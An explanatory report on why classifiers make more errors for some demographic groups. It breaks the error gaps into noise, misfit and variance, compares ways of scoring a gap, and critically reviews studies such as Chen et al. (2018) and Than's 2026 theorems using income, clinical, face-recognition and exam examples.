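# Why classifiers learn some demographic groups less well, and whether more complex models close the gap

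## What it means for a group to be harder to classify

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay a loan. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from past examples whose correct answers are recorded. Classifiers often make more mistakes about some demographic groups than others, and since about 2016 many researchers in algorithmic fairness have tried to measure and remove these differences. Often the cause is that the training data contain few examples of the group with more errors. But differences also appear when every group has the same number of examples. One group then seems harder to learn, and whether a larger or more flexible model can be expected to help depends on what "harder" means.

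*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes a voice disorder detector that labels speakers as healthy or disordered. It uses the same kind of input for everyone but does poorly on younger and older speakers. At first the researchers suspected the training data, because the age and gender groups differed in size and in how common disorders were. The system might have learned just to call young people healthy and old people disordered. The researchers retrained it on batches with equal numbers of speakers from every group, half of them healthy and half disordered, but the poor performance persisted. The system could not tell healthy from disordered speakers in the younger and older groups. After they calibrated its scores separately for each group, it tended to give everyone in a group whichever label was more common there.

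Drawing equal batches does not add new speakers. If a group has few speakers, each one is drawn more often. The experiment therefore makes unequal class proportions an unlikely cause, but a shortage of distinct speakers remains a possible one.

### The basic vocabulary

Features are the information a classifier receives about a person (here, measurements of a recording), and the label is the answer it should give. Training searches for a rule that makes few mistakes on average over the training examples. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) point out that accuracy averaged over examples generally differs from accuracy averaged over groups. If nine in ten examples come from group A, a rule that reduces A's error by one percentage point lowers the average error even if it raises group B's error by eight points. They add that the risk of such a trade-off is greater with less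 flexible models, or when no feature lets the model tell the groups apart.

The harder group to classify is the one with the higher test error when the classifier is trained on balanced data, meaning equal numbers of examples from each group. Test error is the share of people outside the training data whom the classifier gets wrong, and it includes both false positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier calls positive, such as healthy speakers it labels disordered. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses. An error gap is the difference between two groups' error rates under the same classifier.

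A model's capacity is the range of rules it can express. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) has far more capacity than a straight line through the data. A model with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized, and can usually fit its training data exactly, including accidental patterns. Many different rules may fit equally well, and some of them rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label for most training examples but fails for some group. Hair length is an obvious candidate in software that guesses gender from photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found unequal performance on women with different lengths of hair. But the inequality across gender and skin tone persisted in a classifier that ignored hair, so hair length was not the main cause.

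Balanced data also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. That work's training photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, but they were stereotypical celebrities. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru (2025) trained identical networks on the two most balanced of the face collections audited, and both still misgendered women more often than men. Results for text are mixed. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), error stayed higher for people of colour than for White users at equal amounts of training data, but the paper also reports that balanced models closed the performance gap and did worse overall.

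### Three questions inside "harder to learn"

If the gap remains even when the data are balanced, someone who says that group B is harder to learn might mean any of three things.

If two people in group B have identical features but different labels, any rule that gives them the same prediction gets one of them wrong. The error that remains with the best possible rule for those features is called noise, or Bayes error, and no model of any size can get below it. Gupta and colleagues give the example of judging people's weight by eye, which is harder when they wear loose clothes. In education, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) note in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that the American entrance exams SAT and ACT predict performance less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White and Asian students. Data often leave out campus climate and family support, which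 could matter a lot for Black and Hispanic students. This noise depends on the features as much as on the people, so recording more informative features reduces it.

A model may classify a group poorly because even the best rule in its model class fits that group badly, although the features contain enough information to do better. This kind of error is misfit (statisticians call it "bias", which is confusing in a field where that word also means unfairness). Misfit can affect one group alone, if that group's pattern is curved and the model can only draw straight lines. It can also arise because the groups need different rules. A group-blind model, which does not receive group membership as an input, has to treat everyone with the same features alike, whereas a group-aware model can use a different rule for each group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) allows each group its own best rule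 from the outset, and gives a good reason: if group A's best rule also suited group B, one could learn it from A's data alone. Misfit also covers models that could express the right rule but whose training does not tend towards it, as when they rely on spurious correlations.

A classifier trained on a different thousand examples would have learned a somewhat different rule, and the error due to this dependence on the sample is called variance. *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models* (2020) raises the possibility of such error in predictions for surgical patients. The total sample was reasonably large, but it included few deaths and kidney injuries, so a flexible classifier may not have had enough data on Black patients to make full use of the features.

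Noise, misfit and variance need to be considered separately because a model's capacity affects each differently. More capacity does not reduce noise. It can remove misfit entirely, but it may well increase variance, since a model that can express more rules has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a separate limit on equal performance for each of the three. A measured error rate does not distinguish them. The voice detector's failure with young speakers would look the same if their recordings carried no sign of disorder, if the model could not express the sign, or if there were too few distinct young voices to learn it from.

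### Base rates and prejudiced labels

A group's base rate is how common the outcome is in it. Unequal base rates can produce something that resembles an error gap. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) predicted whether students at four-year American colleges would earn a bachelor's degree, using 27 predictors such as grades, family background and type of school. The table gives the results for one of their models, a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. A false negative is a student who graduated although the model predicted they would not. The last column was calculated for this report by weighting the paper's two error rates by the base rate.

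| Group | Base rate (graduated) | False negative rate | False positive rate | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 24% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 25% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. This is true of false negatives, the error that could deny a capable applicant a place. But false positive rates are lower for these students, and total error rates are nearly equal across groups, with the rate for White students slightly the highest. The 2025 article gives somewhat different false positive rates, which put total error rates between 23% and 28%, with the highest for Black students. So these data don't establish that any group is harder to classify overall, though they do show a large difference between groups in which mistakes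 the model makes. A model that cannot tell who will graduate does best on average by predicting the more common outcome, and it will favor that outcome most strongly in groups where nearly three-quarters graduate. This is probably only part of the explanation, because graduation rates differ much less between groups than false positive rates do.

Equal base rates do not guarantee equal error. The voice detector's error rates still differed between groups even though each group's training data was half healthy and half disordered.

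Prejudiced labels are a separate problem, because test error is measured against them. If managers underrated women's work, a classifier that reproduces their ratings perfectly has zero test error but is wrong about women. *Recovering from Biased Data* separates label prejudice from difficulty by giving both groups the same base rate and the same irreducible error, then corrupting the labels. With real data, there are no uncorrupted labels for comparison. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how misleading this could be for COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict reoffending. It treats the recorded outcomes of Black defendants as correct and assumes errors in those of white defendants. Under some of these assumptions, the true gap could have the opposite sign from the measured one. An error gap is therefore always relative to a set of labels,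 and more capacity only brings a model closer to what those labels record.

### Three ways to score a gap

If *a* is the error rate for the better-served group and *b* is the error rate for the worse-served group, the difference is *b* − *a*, the ratio is *b*/*a*, and the worst-group error is *b*. A new model can be an improvement by one of these measures but not by another.

| | Error rates | Difference | Ratio | Worst-group error |
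|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 20% |
| Better model | 2% and 6% | 4 points | 3 | 6% |
| Levelling down | 20% and 20% | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Both errors tiny | 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 | 0.1% |

With the better model, the difference between the two groups' error rates shrinks, but the ratio grows because errors fall by 80% in the better-served group and only 70% in the other. The worst-off group still gains a lot. Inequality has therefore worsened as measured by the ratio but more than halved as measured by the difference.

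The third row shows why worst-group error is worth tracking. Levelling down narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off, yet it scores perfectly on both other measures. It also happens in practice. When Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to have equal accuracy across groups, accuracy on the other groups tended to fall towards that of the group that was hardest to classify.

Than argues for comparing error rates by their ratio rather than their difference. A one-point difference hardly matters between error rates of 51% and 50%, but between 2% and 1% it means one group has twice the error rate. If a new model reduces every group's errors, the difference can shrink simply because all the rates are lower, even while one group's share of the harm grows. Capping the difference also doesn't cap the ratio, which equals 1 plus the difference divided by the lower error rate, *a*,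 because *a* can be arbitrarily small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a common research convention that treats a difference below 0.1 in positive prediction rates as broadly acceptable. Applied to error rates, the same cut-off would accept a classifier that misclassifies 1% of one group and 10% of another. Than also cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which uses a ratio, though of selection rates rather than error rates.

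The argument holds as long as the errors are large enough to matter. When both are tiny, the ratio is misleading. In Than's illustration, one group's error falls in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of examples *n* grows, and the other's in proportion to 1/*n*². At a thousand examples, the errors are 0.1% and 0.0001%, so the ratio is a thousand even though the classifier almost never fails for either group. Than fixes this by setting a floor *c* and dividing by *a* or *c*, whichever is larger. With a floor of 1%, the last row of the table scores 0.1 instead of 10. This works, but choosing the floor requires a judgement about which errors are negligible, which depends on the consequences of an error.

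In face recognition, which type of error shows the larger gap between groups can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. These systems compare two photographs and declare a match if a similarity score passes a threshold. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined published error rates of 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups. In their sample data, the rate of missed matches ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, and the rate of false matches from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The gap in missed matches is much larger as a difference (5.25 percentage points against about 0.05), but the gap in false matches is about ten times larger as a ratio (about 50 against 5). False matches had almost no effect on a proposed fairness score based on differences unless the user gave them more than 99%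 of the weight. Another score, based on ratios, had no upper limit and could not be computed when some group had no errors.

Large ratios between groups' error rates also call for caution because they can partly reflect how many people from each group are in the database. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, includes an algorithm whose false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women. The database it searched held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave them more chances of a false match. This can explain only a small part of the 200-fold difference, but NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases.

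It is sensible to publish each group's error rates, because readers can use them to calculate any of the scores but can't work out the rates from a score alone. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the false match rates of the best and worst groups alongside the ratio and several other summaries. The international standard for biometric systems calls for both differences and ratios and, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), does not prescribe a single score.

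### When a gap closes and when it shifts

Suppose half the members of each group are actually positive. The classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 5% for group A, but 5% and 20% for group B. Lowering the score that a member of B needs for a positive result could change B's rates to 20% false positives and 5% false negatives. This closes the gap in false negatives, but B's overall error stays at 12.5%, against 5% for A, and the classifier is no better at telling B's positives from its negatives.

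Moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a gap that this trade cannot remove. With the face matcher ArcFace, photographs of two different women score as more alike than photographs of two different men, and scores for photographs of the same woman extend lower than those for the same man. The same-person and different-person score distributions are therefore closer together for women (their d-prime, a measure of separation, is lower). A stricter threshold for women would produce fewer false matches but even more missed ones.

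A gap can also move into a smaller subgroup. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for men and 10% for women of every age. A new model lowers women's average to 5%, but the rate is 3% for the youngest 90% of women and 23% for the oldest 10%. The gap between men and women has disappeared, but the error rate for the oldest women has more than doubled. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) proposes a way to find such cases by computing the gap under each of two models within many subgroups and looking for the subgroups where it changes most. The method keeps the sign of each gap, because otherwise a gap that reversed direction but stayed the same size would look unchanged.

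A gap closes, partly or wholly, when it shrinks on a stated score because the harder group's error falls. The false positive and false negative gaps must also not widen, and no measured subgroup can end up worse off. A gap shifts when it narrows in one of these comparisons and widens in another. If a test set is divided finely enough, the new model will do worse on some small subgroup by chance, so a claim that a gap has shifted needs a subgroup large enough to rule out chance.

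## Three sources of an error gap: noise, misfit and variance

The usual way to split an error gap into its sources comes from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018). Many fairness methods at the time constrained the model until the groups' errors matched, which often made it less accurate. Chen and colleagues argued that this makes little sense if the gap comes from too few examples or uninformative features, because better data could then reduce both the gap and the errors. To identify the source of a gap, they applied the general theory of prediction error in Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000) to each group separately.

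### How a group's error splits

Training the same learning algorithm many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, gives somewhat different predictions for any one person. The average of these is the typical prediction. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected error for people with the same features. Noise is the error of the best prediction, misfit is the error of the typical prediction measured against the best one, and variance is the average error of the individual runs measured against the typical one.

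The arithmetic is simplest under squared loss, where the model outputs a probability and the error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Suppose 60% of people with certain features earn over $50,000. The best prediction for them is 0.6, and the noise is its average error, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Now suppose half of all training samples lead the algorithm to predict 0.3 for these people, and the other half 0.7. The average prediction is 0.5, so misfit is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 and variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Noise, misfit and variance add up to 0.29. This matches the average error of the two predictions, which is 0.33 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.7.

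Averaging over everyone in a group gives the group's expected error, and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the gap:

*error = noise + misfit + variance*

*gap = (difference in noise) + (difference in misfit) + (difference in variance)*

Chen and colleagues define the best prediction using both a person's features and their group. Any extra errors a group-blind model makes because it lacks the group as an input therefore count as misfit, even if no better group-blind model is possible.

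The gap depends only on how noise, misfit and variance differ between the groups, so variance that is high but equal in both contributes nothing. Differences with opposite signs can also cancel. Suppose group A has noise of 0.10 and misfit of 0.05, group B has noise of 0.14 and misfit of 0.01, and variance is negligible. Both groups have an error of 0.15. A model flexible enough to remove the misfit would reduce the error to 0.10 for A and 0.14 for B, which helps both groups but creates a gap of 0.04.

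### A worked example

In a more typical case, B is worse off on all three counts. The numbers below are invented, again in squared loss.

| | Noise | Misfit | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, group A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Simple model, group B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| *Gap* | *0.04* | *0.06* | *0.05* | *0.15* |
| Flexible model, group A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
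| Flexible model, group B | 0.14 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| *Gap* | *0.04* | *0* | *0.08* | *0.12* |

The flexible model removes all the misfit, which on its own would cut the gap by 0.06. But it also fits more of the chance patterns in the sample, which raises B's error more than A's and cancels half of that reduction. The gap falls from 0.15 to 0.12, the ratio from 2 to 1.8 and worst-group error from 0.30 to 0.27. Group A's error does not change. If B's variance had risen to 0.17 instead of 0.13, the gap would have grown to 0.16, even with all the misfit removed.

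The more useful change is in the sources of the gap. Misfit is the largest part of the simple model's gap, while variance accounts for two-thirds of the flexible model's gap and can be reduced with more data. If the researchers collect ten times as many examples and variance falls to a tenth, the simple model's gap shrinks only to 0.105, because the misfit remains. The flexible model's gap shrinks to 0.048, most of which is noise. Adding flexibility and data together therefore reduces the gap more than testing either alone would suggest.

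Group B can have higher variance even if both groups supply equally many examples. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a single predictor fitted to both groups. Both groups share its estimation errors, but these can reduce accuracy more in one group because its features have a different distribution. For instance, a slightly wrong slope affects predictions much more for people far from the average than for people near it.

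### Yes-or-no predictions

Most error rates in the fairness literature use zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, instead of squared error. Under zero-one loss, the typical prediction is the majority vote of models trained on different samples, and the expected error is no longer a simple sum of noise, misfit and variance.

Take people of whom 80% earn over $50,000. The best prediction is "yes", which is wrong 20% of the time. A model that says "no" is wrong 80% of the time, so each departure from the best prediction costs an extra 60 percentage points. In general, if the noise for these people is *N* and a share *d* of training samples lead to a departure from the best prediction, their expected error is

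*N* + (1 − 2*N*) × *d*

This is a rearrangement of the formula that Domingos proved for two-class problems. If *d* is 30%, the error is 38%. The typical prediction is right, the variance is 30%, and more variance would raise the error. If *d* is 70%, the error is 62%. The variance is still 30%, because 30% of runs disagree with the majority, but now the majority is wrong. If the algorithm becomes less stable, so that 45% of runs disagree with the wrong majority, *d* falls to 55% and the error to 53%. The added variance reduces the error because, with only two classes, a run that deviates from the wrong answer gives the right one.

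Domingos suggests that this helps explain why very unstable methods, such as decision trees, often classify well. If a simple model is consistently wrong about many members of group B, a more erratic model may be right about them more often, even if its typical prediction is no better. Reducing variance can therefore increase a group's error. A common way to reduce it is to train many models and let them vote, which in the last example would raise the error from 53% to 80%.

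Under the formula, a prediction that departs from a group's rule raises the expected error by 1 − 2*N*, which shrinks as noise grows. With 40% noise, the increase is only 20 percentage points. The same instability therefore raises the error rate less in a noisy group, so a comparison of error rates can understate how much worse the model has learned that group's rule.

### Why unequal noise prevents equal error at no cost

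Chen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets additional information or has more misfit or variance than the best rule. This is because equal error would require differences in misfit and variance to offset the difference in noise exactly, and the best rule has neither misfit nor variance.

Under squared loss, misfit and variance are never negative, so a group's error can't fall below its noise. If noise is 0.10 in group A and 0.14 in group B, the two errors can only be equal at 0.14 or higher. Equalizing them therefore requires group A to have at least 0.04 of avoidable error. This is levelling down, and Chen and colleagues say most fairness methods do something like it when noise is unequal. They consider it ethically unjustifiable to randomize some predictions for this purpose in clinical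 tasks such as scoring how severely ill a patient is.

Under the proposition, a model can still have equal errors by accident, as in the earlier example, where both were 0.15. But the equality won't last as the model improves, because the gap approaches the difference in noise as the model approaches the best rule.

The same argument works for the total error rate, since no rule can get below the noise level in either group. It is weaker for false negatives alone. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone has no false negatives in any group, however noisy the outcomes, though it produces more false positives. The "noise" in a false negative rate is the false negative rate of the most accurate rule, and other rules can have a lower one.

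### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The best known is Adult, which contains US census records from 32,561 people, two-thirds of them men. The task is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women do. The researchers trained a random forest without using sex as an input.

The classifier missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. It wrongly labelled 11.1% of the other men as high earners, against 3.3% of the other women. The total error rate was higher for men by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, plus or minus 6.9. Men also had more training examples, so a shortage of examples is not a natural explanation for that gap. The false negative rate was six points higher for women, but that difference is within the margin of error for a single split of the data.

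Chen and colleagues retrained the forest on samples of different sizes, averaging over 50 trials, to see how much of the gap more data could remove. The false negative gap fell by 40% as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The people and the features stayed the same, so the forest must have come closer to the best rule, through lower variance and perhaps lower misfit. They then fitted the curve α*n*^−β + δ to each group's error, where *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks to zero as *n* grows, leaving δ, which is noise plus any lasting misfit.

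Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data gives gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives. The forest's false positive gap on the ordinary training set was already 0.078, so more of the same data would apparently not shrink it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect base rates, as in the graduation data, and the rest could be noise or misfit.

The researchers therefore tried to estimate the noise directly, by three methods.

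| Method | Noise for men | Noise for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |

The nearest-neighbour ranges don't overlap, and Chen and colleagues conclude that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. Taken at face value, those ranges put the difference in noise between 3 and 15 points, so noise could explain anywhere from a third of the 8.5-point gap to all of it. But the estimates also vary by method. Men's noise is 10% or more by one method and 4% or less by another, and the estimates for women are inconsistent in the same way. The methods all indicate that men's outcomes are harder to predict, but they don't reliably establish how much harder.

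An average gap can also hide larger gaps within subgroups. Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' salaries better for men, and that finer job categories might help.

The second dataset holds clinical notes on 25,879 adult patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression, a simple linear model, used the words in the first 48 hours of notes to predict who would die in hospital. Among five ethnic groups, error was highest for patients recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients, although White patients were the largest group. Base rates don't fully explain these differences, since Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates but similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%).

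Chen and colleagues sorted the notes into 50 topics and looked for those with the widest gaps. For cancer patients, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for "Other", with White patients at 19%, Asian patients at 22% and Black patients at 25%. More training data seemed unlikely to reduce these errors, so they recommend collecting more features, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history. That would be right if the remaining error is noise. But it could equally be misfit, because a linear model that counts words could be missing combinations of words that matter, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The gap between 12% and 30% may also be partly due to chance, since the whole dataset contains only 832 Hispanic patients and a search of 50 topics for the widest gaps will find some that chance has widened.

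Variance appears to dominate in the third dataset, of 13,244 online book reviews. A random forest predicted star ratings from the text, with a squared error of 0.22 for reviews of books by men and 0.36 for reviews of books by women. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The fitted curves level off at almost the same value for both groups, which suggests that enough data would close the gap, especially if it came from reviews of women's books. But that value is about 0.001, which would mean the text determines the rating almost perfectly. Readers who write much the same thing often give different numbers of stars, so the curves probably underestimate the noise. In a simulation where they knew the true noise, Chen and colleagues also found that extrapolating from small samples did not recover it reliably.

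### Telling noise from misfit

Variance is easy to measure by retraining the model on many resampled versions of the data and recording how much its predictions change. Noise is harder to measure because the direct method is to find many people with identical features and see how often their outcomes differ. Such matches are rare with 105 features, as in Adult after coding. If two similar people have different outcomes, the cause could be chance or a fine pattern that separates them. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee how quickly its estimate of noise approaches the truth. Misfit is measured from the best possible prediction, so a researcher who doesn't know the noise can know only the sum of noise and misfit.

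The nearest-neighbour method shows how errors caused by limited data can be mistaken for noise. It predicts each person's outcome from those of the most similar people in the data. With unlimited data, a rule that copies the single nearest case makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible rule, so the noise lies between half of this rule's error rate and all of it. With limited data, the nearest person may not be very similar, and the rule makes further errors that aren't due to noise. Half its error rate can then be higher than the noise, perhaps by more in one group than the other.

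Newer methods have not solved the problem. Some use soft labels, which record how likely each answer is instead of a single answer. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) includes a case where such a method estimated a Bayes error higher than the test error of an image classifier. The true Bayes error can't be higher than a classifier's test error, apart from chance variation in the test set.

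Researchers can judge a larger model without knowing the noise. If two models receive the same features and are tested on the same people, the noise is the same for both and cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. This leaves the change in misfit and variance, and researchers can estimate the variance by resampling. In the worked example, the gap falls by 0.03 while the difference in variance rises by 0.03, so the difference in misfit must have fallen by 0.06.

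The noise term cancels exactly between models under squared loss. Chen and colleagues state this result generally, but they acknowledge in their appendix that under zero-one loss the noise term has a weight that depends on the model. In the formula *N* + (1 − 2*N*) × *d*, only the first *N* cancels between models. One can still measure how much the larger model has changed the total error from misfit and variance in each group, but dividing that error cleanly between the two requires knowing the noise.

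Variance also makes the gap hard to measure. Chen and colleagues decompose the expected gap, averaged over training samples, but most studies report the gap of one trained model, which could have been different with another sample. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained sets of 101 models on resampled data and checked how often two of them agreed about the same person. For about half the people in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, two models agreed less than 70% of the time, and the pattern was nearly identical across racial groups. Variance there is large and adds little to the expected gap, but it can make any single model look unfair in either direction. On Adult, predictions were less stable for men, so variance may partly explain why men have more errors.

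Cooper and colleagues found that error rates became nearly equal between groups on almost every benchmark once they combined many models and declined to predict where the models disagreed. Adult, split by sex, was one of two exceptions. I don't think this proves that most gaps are only variance, because declining to predict also removes the people who are hardest to classify. On Adult, one version of the method would have misclassified nearly 40% of the people it set aside, while ordinary random forests misclassified 17% of everyone. The warning about single models still applies to any study that compares one small model with one large one.

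Other papers divide the gap differently, and their terms don't always match noise, misfit and variance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the part that the data distribution makes unavoidable from the part that comes from building the model. It defines the unavoidable part as the best accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping group differences below a chosen limit, so this part depends on that limit as well as on the noise. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, existing fairness methods already come close to that accuracy.

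*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a tool that searches for subgroups a model serves badly and labels each problem as bias or variance. Here "variance" means how widely one model's errors scatter within a subgroup. That scatter includes noise, so high variance may only reflect less predictable outcomes. It doesn't establish Debelak's suggestion that the model has learned the subgroup's features less well.

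### Than's three theorems

In June 2026, Than published three theorems on the task, the finite training sample and the model class, which correspond roughly to noise, variance and misfit. Each theorem compares a group B with everyone else using a ratio *r*, which is everyone else's error divided by B's error. When the two errors are equal, *r* = 1.

The task theorem concerns noise, and it restates Proposition 1 with a lower bound on overall error. If the best possible rule still has an error of *f* on group B, then any rule with *r* of at most 1 has an overall error of at least *r* × *f*. (For larger *r* the bound is *r* × *f* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is B's share of the population.) At equality, overall error is at least *f*, because everyone has the same error as B and B's error can't fall below *f*. With noise of 10% in A and 14% in B and groups of equal size, the best rule has an overall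 error of 12%, and equality raises it to at least 14%.

Noise forces a choice between accuracy and equality only when the groups have different amounts of it. If both groups have 10% noise, the most accurate rule possible has a 10% error in each, so it treats them equally and still satisfies the theorem's bound. Than's summary of the theorem, "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", therefore does not follow.

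The model-class theorem is the same inequality, except that *f* is now the lowest error on B that any rule in the model class can reach. The same exception applies when both groups have equal floors. This theorem is the most favourable to larger models, because added capacity can lower *f* directly. It doesn't cover an important kind of misfit, though. A class may contain one rule that is perfect for B and another that is perfect for everyone else, but no rule that is perfect for both. Both floors are then zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, but any rule in the class will still make errors on at least one group.

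The finite-data theorem is the most ambitious, since it concerns tasks where some rule makes no errors. Than's proof gives everyone in B the same label and divides everyone else into at least 2*n* cells of equal size, where *n* is the number of training examples. A coin flip decides the label of each cell. The examples can reach at most *n* cells, so at least half the cells remain unseen, and on those the learner is wrong half the time on average. Its expected error outside B is therefore at least 1/4. The ratio divides the error outside B by B's error, or by the floor *c* if that is larger. Neither divisor can exceed 1, so the expected ratio is also at least 1/4.

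This bound does not support Than's conclusion that no learner can reliably avoid unequal performance. A lower bound of 1/4 allows a ratio of 1, which is exact equality, and even allows B to have four times the error of everyone else. To establish a disparity against the people outside B, the proof would have to show that the ratio exceeds 1. That requires an upper limit on B's error, which the proof does not contain. A learner that ignores the data and flips a coin for each person is useless, but its expected error is 50% in both groups on every task. The theorem does establish the classical result that no learner can guarantee low error on every task from a finite sample.

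Than's task still shows that finite data can produce a very large gap without any noise. Any sensible learner would quickly learn that everyone in B has the same label. If its error on B is close to zero and *c* is 1%, the expected ratio is about 25 or more, because one group has a trivial rule and the other has thousands of unrelated labels to memorize. Than attributes the effect to small groups being under-represented in the sample, but in the proof the errors fall on the people outside B, and the argument works the same way whether they are 1% of the population or 99%.

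Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. This conclusion rests on a corollary that expected overall error on the worst task is at least *c* × (1 − *p*)/4, for any *c* up to 1. If one keeps *c* relatively high, so that the ratio stays meaningful, and lowers it only slowly as data accumulate, this bound falls slowly too. But *c* is part of the score and has no effect on what the learner does. With *c* = 1 and groups of equal size, the same corollary puts worst-case error at 12.5% or more for any amount of data. Neither exponentially many examples nor giving up on fairness would help, because the labels on the worst task have no pattern to learn.

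## When the features say less about one group

Noise sets a minimum error for each group, and this minimum can be higher for one group even when the dataset records the same features for everyone. The simplest case has one feature and two classes.

### One blood test, two groups

Suppose doctors use a blood test to tell sick patients from healthy ones in two groups, A and B. Half the patients in each group are sick. In each group, the results for sick patients and for healthy patients each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients average 2 units higher than healthy ones in group A, but only 1 unit higher in group B.

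The best rule in either group is to call patients sick if their result is above the midpoint between the two averages. In group A, the midpoint is one standard deviation from each average, so the rule misclassifies 15.9% of patients. In group B, it is only half a standard deviation from each, so the rule misclassifies 30.9%.

A neural network with a billion parameters could not improve on either number. It would receive only one result per patient, so it could only classify each result as sick or healthy. Sick patients are more common at every value above the midpoint and healthy patients at every value below it, so a cutoff at the midpoint makes the fewest mistakes.

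Better measurement does reduce B's lowest possible error. Averaging four independent results for each patient halves the standard deviation, while the class averages stay 1 unit apart. The class averages are then two standard deviations apart, and the lowest possible error falls from 30.9% to 15.9%.

This assumes that all the spread within a class comes from the test. If half the variance reflects lasting differences between patients, repeating the test can't average them away. Averaging four results would then lower B's floor only to 26.4%, and unlimited repeats only to 24.0%. Lowering it further would require a different kind of test.

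### Measuring how well the classes separate

Most real datasets have many features, and few of them follow a normal curve. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, measure the separation between a group's classes by a quantity called Chernoff information. If P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the probabilities of the features x among the group's negatives and positives, it is

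*C* = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all values of x, and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. The sum reflects how much the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, it equals 1 and *C* is zero. The less they overlap, the larger *C* becomes. For two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages *d* apart, *C* is *d*²/8, which gives 0.5 for group A's blood test and 0.125 for group B's. Independent measurements add their Chernoff information, so B needs exactly four tests to match A.

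*C* only approximates the best possible error, and it can rank two groups in the wrong order. Suppose one group's test gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, while another group's test comes back blank for half the patients and is always right for the rest. The lowest possible error is 10% for the first group and 25% for the second, since half the guesses about blank results will be wrong. But *C* is 0.51 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, so the second group would look easier to classify.

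In an example from Dutta and colleagues, an exam is used to separate qualified from unqualified candidates. Qualified candidates score 4 on average in both groups, while unqualified candidates average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. *C* is therefore 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the unprivileged group. With the best cut-off for each group, the exam rejects 2.3% of qualified candidates in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group. Dutta and colleagues prove that when *C* differs between groups, the most accurate rules for the two groups reject qualified candidates at different rates, as measured by the same kind of approximation. Equalizing these rates makes the rule for at least one group less accurate.

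There are two simple ways to equalize the wrongful rejection rates here. One is to lower the unprivileged group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2. This reduces its wrongful rejections to 2.3%, but 15.9% of its unqualified candidates then pass, and its total error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. The other is to level down by raising the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5, which increases that group's total error from 2.3% to 3.7%.

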